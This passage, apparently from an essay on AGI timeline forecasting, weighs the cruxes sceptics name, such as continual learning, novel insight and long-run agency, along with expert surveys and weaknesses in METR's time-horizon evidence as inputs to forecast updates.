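The AI Futures Project lists no probe, intervention or test of coherence among the inputs to these updates. The nearest equivalent to such evidence in other forecasters' accounts is a failure of transfer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that models trained to reason got much better at mathematics and coding, but not at booking a flight or organizing an event. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened their timeline. They had thought that training on easily checked problems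 might lead to rapid progress on everything else, and now considered that basically ruled out.

This finding is about what whole systems can do, so it passes more of the tests for useful evidence than the orbit or taxi experiments. But it may be going out of date. 80,000 Hours noted in early 2026 that many people thought newer agents, such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork, were starting to close the gap.

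### Rival cruxes

Sceptics of short timelines often name abilities that they think language models lack. A useful crux also needs an observation that would settle it.

**Continual learning.** The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies' spending is a reason to doubt that models will soon learn on the job as people do. The companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which he argues would be pointless if models could soon learn that way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to come from a more brain-like design, also thinks that language models don't learn in the open-ended way that people do throughout their lives.

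Patel's argument isn't conclusive, because a company might train models on Excel to earn money now, or to get better tools for developing a system that can learn for itself. A direct test would put a system in an unfamiliar job for several months, without its developer training it for that job. If it improved about as much as a new employee, it would be hard to keep doubting that it can learn on the job. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is limited evidence of this kind, because each game is short and has fixed rules.

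**Novel insight.** Wyeth wrote in 2025 that new insights from language models would be the main thing to change their forecast, and later suggested testing for this by whether a model could prove a conjecture that mathematicians cared about. AI passed this test many times in 2026. Others set a higher bar. In a discussion of short timelines with the researcher Abram Demski, the writer TsviBT was unwilling to name one specific task, but wanted to see a model understand something deeply enough to find new examples of it, adapt the idea to new constraints and work out what new evidence implied.

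A single success can't settle a crux of that kind, because someone can always attribute it to shallower abilities. A fairer test might give a newly invented concept to both a model and a group of researchers, then have experts judge blind which had developed it further. The new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is already some evidence that models can do more than recombine familiar techniques.

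**Long-run agency** is the ability to pursue a goal for weeks, notice when the plan isn't working and change it. METR's time-horizon measure is the best-known evidence on whether systems have it, but its tasks are neater than most jobs. A better test would be a messy, month-long project in which the requirements change and nobody checks the work until the end. If new models' time horizons kept growing while their success at such projects stayed flat, that would support the sceptics.

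*A Bear Case* makes the broader claim that none of the known ways to improve AI will be enough for AGI. It also predicts continued progress, so benchmark gains alone can't refute the claim. Any of the three tests above would be more informative.

### Surveys of experts

In a survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, run by a leading scientific society for AI, 76% of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Eggsyntax, by contrast, gives language models an 80% chance of reaching AGI.

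Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the question. "Scaling up current approaches" could mean only larger models and more data, whereas S also allows refinements to training and the use of tools, so a respondent could have thought in early 2025 that size alone would fail and still believed S. The survey came before most of the progress on ARC's puzzles and all of the 2026 results in mathematics, so it deserves less weight now.

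The LEAP panel's spring 2026 forecast, which had a median of 2050 for AGI, is more recent but also came before METR's November estimate. It is still a reason for caution, because the panel included people who don't spend their time forecasting fast AI progress. A survey that repeated the same questions after each major result and asked people why they had changed their answers would be much more useful for comparing cruxes with actual updates.

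### Weaknesses in the evidence that moved people

METR mostly measures well-specified tasks. METR (2026) found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40–100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. For a model with a five-hour horizon in software, that would mean three to eight minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On a set of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between how much a job paid and how often a model succeeded, although better-paid jobs presumably take people longer.

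In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, discusses whether test tasks need to be realistic or only need to share important features with real ones. METR's tasks probably share many important features with an automated coder's work, but they leave out much of what an AI would have to handle to do all white-collar work, including clients who change their minds and mistakes that nobody notices for months.

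Reliability is also a problem in software. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an even chance of completing some easily checked projects that would take a person years or decades. But it expected 90% reliability only on tasks that would take a person hours or days. A company that can easily check the results can rerun the system when it fails, but this is harder in a hospital or a court.

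Outsiders also can't fully check METR's November estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement and the estimate's wide range. If the true speed-up were at the low end of that range, 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times, and the case for such a large change in the forecast would be much weaker.

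The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates quantities such as time horizon, uplift and computing power. A finding that a network's map of Manhattan is incoherent has no obvious place in such a model unless someone first estimates how much it would slow the growth of one of those quantities. Forecasters who work with trends tend to notice evidence that they can graph, so their leaving world models out of the inputs doesn't prove that world models are irrelevant.

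But there is also a good reason for the omission, since the time horizon already includes any damage that incoherence does to long coding projects. The finding could still be a reason to expect the trend to bend, but Wyeth's bet shows how such an expectation can be wrong.

People with longer timelines often start from different evidence. Wyeth's 2025 post mentions failed predictions of AGI going back to the 1960s, and the argument that interest rates would be very high if investors expected AGI by 2030. Critics replied that too many other things affect interest rates and that most investors weren't thinking about AGI. Wyeth agreed that neither interest rates nor METR's graph was a reliable guide.

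Forecasters within the AI Futures Project who shared a model and most of their evidence still disagreed widely about how late an automated coder might arrive. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that one would arrive by April 2030. Halstead gave the same chance of arrival by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070.
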